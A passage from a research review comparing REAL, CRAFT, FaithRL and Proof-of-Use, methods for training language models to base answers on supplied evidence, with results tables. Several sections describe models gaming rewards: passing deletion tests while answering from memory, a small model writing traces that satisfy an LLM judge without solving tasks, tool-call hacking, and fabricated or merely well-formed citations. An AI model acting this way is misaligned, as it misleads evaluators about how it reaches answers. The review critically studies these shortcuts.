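That can't be the whole explanation. Without the evidence, a model that relied on it entirely would have to guess between two verdicts, so it would be right about half the time and have a sensitivity of about 48. This model was still right on about 86% of claims after the first deletion, and three more deletions made almost no difference. It must have had another source for its verdicts, probably memory or the wording of the claims. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, had reached 79% on Supported and Refuted claims without seeing any evidence. The ordinary model still made some use of the evidence,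 since its accuracy was about 10 points higher when it had the full text.

A model could also pass REAL without using what the evidence states to choose between Supported and Refuted. It could check whether the text contains a sentence that closely matches the claim, answer NEI if there is none, and otherwise give the verdict it remembers and cite the matching sentence. Such a model would still react to nearly every deletion.

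The loss allows this. By the rules of probability,

$$\log P_\theta(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) = \log P_\theta(l^* \mid c, S) + \log P_\theta(E^* \mid l^*, c, S),$$

so a model can do well on the first term by recalling the verdict and on the second by finding sentences that fit it. REAL also removes all the gold evidence at once. Its added examples never show a multi-hop claim with just one hop missing, so the model doesn't have to learn to check that the evidence is complete.

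A fairer comparison would also train the ordinary model on some NEI examples, such as claims paired with unrelated text. If its sensitivity stayed low, the other model's higher sensitivity would be due to the examples with deleted evidence. Deng and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

To look for changes inside the models, Deng and colleagues recorded each model's internal state just before it answered. They measured whether deleting evidence moved that state towards the one the model had when judging the claim from general knowledge alone. Deletion had this effect in the untrained Llama on three of four datasets. The REAL model's state stayed about equally close to its general-knowledge state throughout, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that REAL separates the decision from memorised knowledge. But the REAL model answers NEI after nearly every deletion, and a model that keeps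 giving the same answer could easily show a steady internal state. They also compared the REAL model with the untrained model, not with the one that had ordinary fine-tuning.

The results on new subjects are more encouraging. Neither model had trained on these three datasets:

| Dataset | Verdict accuracy, ordinary | Verdict accuracy, REAL | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
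| SciFact | 90.04 | 89.39 | 9.77 | 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45 | 74.86 | 3.92 | 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | 87.91 | 88.90 | 9.24 | 92.64 |

The response to missing evidence isn't limited to FEVER's subjects or style. On Climate-FEVER, where the evidence is isolated sentences from several sources, it came with an accuracy loss of almost 10 points. REAL may have taught the model to abstain too readily when evidence is scattered. Or the ordinary model may have judged some claims correctly without the evidence, since it was still right on about 78% of these claims after four deletions.

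### CRAFT: rewarding the whole trace

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a model's written reasoning as well as its answer and citations. Their method, CRAFT, uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Each output has a plan, a list of documents, step-by-step reasoning and an answer. It can earn up to one point for each of the following:

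- **Format:** all the parts are there, in the right order.
- **Citations:** the listed documents are exactly the gold ones. Any partial overlap earns half a point.
- **Answer:** it matches the gold answer exactly.
- **Faithfulness:** another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, makes four yes-or-no checks. It asks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only listed documents, makes claims that those documents support and leads to the answer.

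The last reward targets correct answers with bad reasoning. One MuSiQue question asks for the average income in the country of a television programme's creator. The untrained model identified the creator as Aaron Spelling, but confused him with someone else and concluded that he was English. It then gave the American figure, which was correct, but the response failed all four checks.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table shows exact-match accuracy for the 7B model, followed by the share of traces that the judge found faithful overall:

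| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0 / 51.2 | 57.8 / 83.4 | 62.7 / 79.0 |
| CRAFT without the faithfulness reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| CRAFT | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

Accuracy and judged faithfulness rose together, with no sign of a trade-off at this size. But the faithfulness reward added only about 2 points to either score. Most of the improvement came from the other rewards, and much of it didn't need the citation reward. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only format and answers in a version without a document list, judged faithfulness on MuSiQue still rose from 68.5% to 82.6%. Rewarding correct answers seems to produce better-supported traces by itself, at least when the model has to write them out.

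The same judge supplied the training reward and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge accepts. Liu and colleagues compared its decisions with human ones on 500 MuSiQue traces and found 93.0% agreement across the four checks. But most traces passed, so high agreement was easy to reach. The judge passed 25 of the 108 traces in which people found unsupported claims.

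Liu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to describe the written trace and do not claim that the trace recovers the model's internal computation. Their score measures whether the trace is supported and consistent, not whether the model relied on the evidence.

### FaithRL: credit for each step

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, divide the credit for an answer among the steps that led to it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue's full set, which includes questions whose text lacks a necessary fact. If $x_0$ is the share of outputs that were correct before training and $y_0$ the share that were wrong, the reward for an output is

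$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{for a correct answer, or for refusing an unanswerable question}\\ 0 & \text{for refusing an answerable question}\\ -x_0 & \text{for a wrong answer.}\end{cases}$$

Attempting an answerable question is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. With Llama's starting results on this dataset (54.1% correct and 32.8% wrong), the threshold is about 62%.

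A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then checks each sentence of the reasoning against the gold evidence. For this check, Gui and colleagues turn MuSiQue's sub-questions and answers into statements, such as "Freddie Mercury died in year 1991". In the setting they use, training reinforces only the supported steps of an output that scores above its group's average, and discourages only the unsupported steps of one that scores below it. This avoids reinforcing an unsupported step because the model guessed the right answer, or discouraging a supported step because of a later mistake.

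During training, the share of Qwen's steps that passed this check rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while training on outcomes alone did not meaningfully improve it. The method therefore achieves its immediate aim. But the check compares each step with the gold facts, not with what the model read, so a fact recalled from memory passes if it matches. Gui and colleagues' prompt allows the model to use its own knowledge. A sound step that follows another route through the text would fail.

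To test the models on new data, Gui and colleagues removed a gold document from some HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, which made refusal the correct response. These are Qwen's results on HotpotQA, in percent:

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 17.7 | 79.2 |
| Plain GRPO, correct outcomes only | 86.8 | 11.1 | 81.6 |
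| The new outcome reward only | 82.0 | 7.5 | 85.6 |
| Step credit only | 83.2 | 7.1 | 73.1 |
| FaithRL (both) | 79.8 | 8.3 | 92.4 |

With Qwen, FaithRL beats plain GRPO overall here only because it refuses more of the unanswerable questions. On answerable ones, it is 7 points less accurate and refuses about 12%, compared with 2% for plain GRPO. Refusals rose by roughly 10 points whether or not the evidence was there, so much of the change could be greater caution. That explanation fits Llama less well, since its refusals rose by 23 points on unanswerable questions and by only 4 on answerable ones.

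Step credit, the part of the method that deals most directly with evidence, had mixed effects on its own. Averaged over the three datasets, it cut Qwen's wrong answers from 14.4% with plain GRPO to 12.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 82.8% to 77.8%. Gui and colleagues' overall score, which weighs the two against each other, rose from 22.5 to 27.5. But on unanswerable HotpotQA questions, Qwen refused less often than before any training.

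The choice of questions also weakens refusal as a test of whether a model answers from memory. Gui and colleagues kept an unanswerable question only if an untrained Qwen2.5-7B never gave the original answer in 32 attempts. This filter removes faulty questions, but it also removes those whose answers a model could most easily remember while ignoring the gap in the text.

### When the test becomes the target

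If a model closely matches the gold evidence before it is trained on such evidence, it can at least find relevant sentences. After training on thousands of gold lists, the match may also reflect the annotators' habits. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER raised Llama's evidence F1 on FEVER from 62.2 to 80.0, but lowered it on SciFact from 65.6 to 53.7 and on Climate-FEVER from 64.6 to 44.7. On both of the latter datasets, the model missed far more gold sentences than before. FEVER's guidelines had told annotators to mark as little as possible, and the model had probably learned to do the same. Adding the extra evidence labels removed the drop on both datasets.

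A model may also learn how to format citations before it learns what to cite. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) reports that its models learned to write citations in the required format much better than to name the right evidence. A reward that checks only the format would give full credit to a well-formed citation of the wrong evidence.

When CRAFT's smallest model, with 0.5B parameters, was trained to output only reasoning and an answer, it never gave an exactly correct answer on any of the three datasets. Yet the judge rated 85% to 92% of its traces faithful, up from 5% to 14% before training. A trace can be well supported and still fail to answer the question, so the judge wasn't necessarily wrong each time. But the model had clearly learned to produce traces that the judge accepted without learning to solve the task.

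Rewards for finding evidence have similar gaps. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) points out that some earlier methods credit documents one at a time, so finding a single supporting document can earn the reward. A model could then earn it by finding the document that contains the answer and skipping the first hop. The paper's own method rewards coverage of the whole set of supporting documents, which closes that gap but still doesn't require the model to connect them.

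In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem, which they call tool-call hacking, in models that search for information. Training usually rewards a correct answer and a properly formatted search, and a model can earn both rewards without using the search results in its reasoning. Their remedy includes a reward for responding to damaged evidence. After each search, the model outputs whether the results were helpful and which ones it used. If the output is "yes", the program degrades the cited text and compares the model's probability of outputting "yes" before ($q$) and after ($q'$). The reward is $q - q'$, so it is positive when degrading the text lowers that probability.

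This comes closer to testing reliance than a comparison with gold labels does. But it rewards a change in how the model assesses the text, and a model could learn to recognise damaged passages and still answer from memory. Ma and colleagues add a separate reward for agreement between the final answer and the evidence, but a model could also earn that reward by answering from memory.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes testing whether training causes such behaviour by comparing versions of the same model from successive stages of training. Some of the test questions have no correct source, so any citation given for them is fabricated. The same design could show at which stage a model's citations begin to match the gold evidence better without its answers becoming more sensitive to that evidence.

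### Tests outside the training target

Models trained with each of the three 2026 methods did well on some data they hadn't been trained on. Liu and colleagues found that CRAFT raised the 7B model's accuracy on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles, from 56.6% to 63.5% and its judged faithfulness from 19.0% to 48.7%. Gui and colleagues also tested two sets of mathematics problems. On the easier one, GSM8K, the model trained with FaithRL solved 86.9% of problems, compared with 72.3% for plain GRPO, and 74.1% of its steps matched the reference solutions, compared with 67.5%. The GSM8K results suggest a broader improvement in reasoning, but mathematics problems don't come with documents that a model could use or ignore.

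New data is only half of what a held-out test needs, because the model may still face the same kind of test it trained for:

| Method | New data | Test of reliance on the text | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | SciFact, Climate-FEVER, Check-COVID | Deleting cited sentences, much as in training | Changed evidence, one missing hop, deletion of uncited text |
| CRAFT | MultiHopRAG | None | Deleted or changed evidence, a different judge |
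| FaithRL | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, mathematics | Refusing when a gold document is missing, much as in training | Changed evidence, invented names |

Changing the evidence to contradict what a model remembers would be especially informative. A model that looks for a relevant sentence and then answers from memory would give the wrong verdict, even if it had learned to abstain whenever the sentence was missing. VitaminC's paired Wikipedia edits already provide many such cases.

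Developers can also train on changed evidence, which is a better target than deletion because detecting a missing sentence doesn't help the model. Models can still learn shortcuts, though. Aarnes and Setty's model, for example, learned to check only whether two numbers were close.
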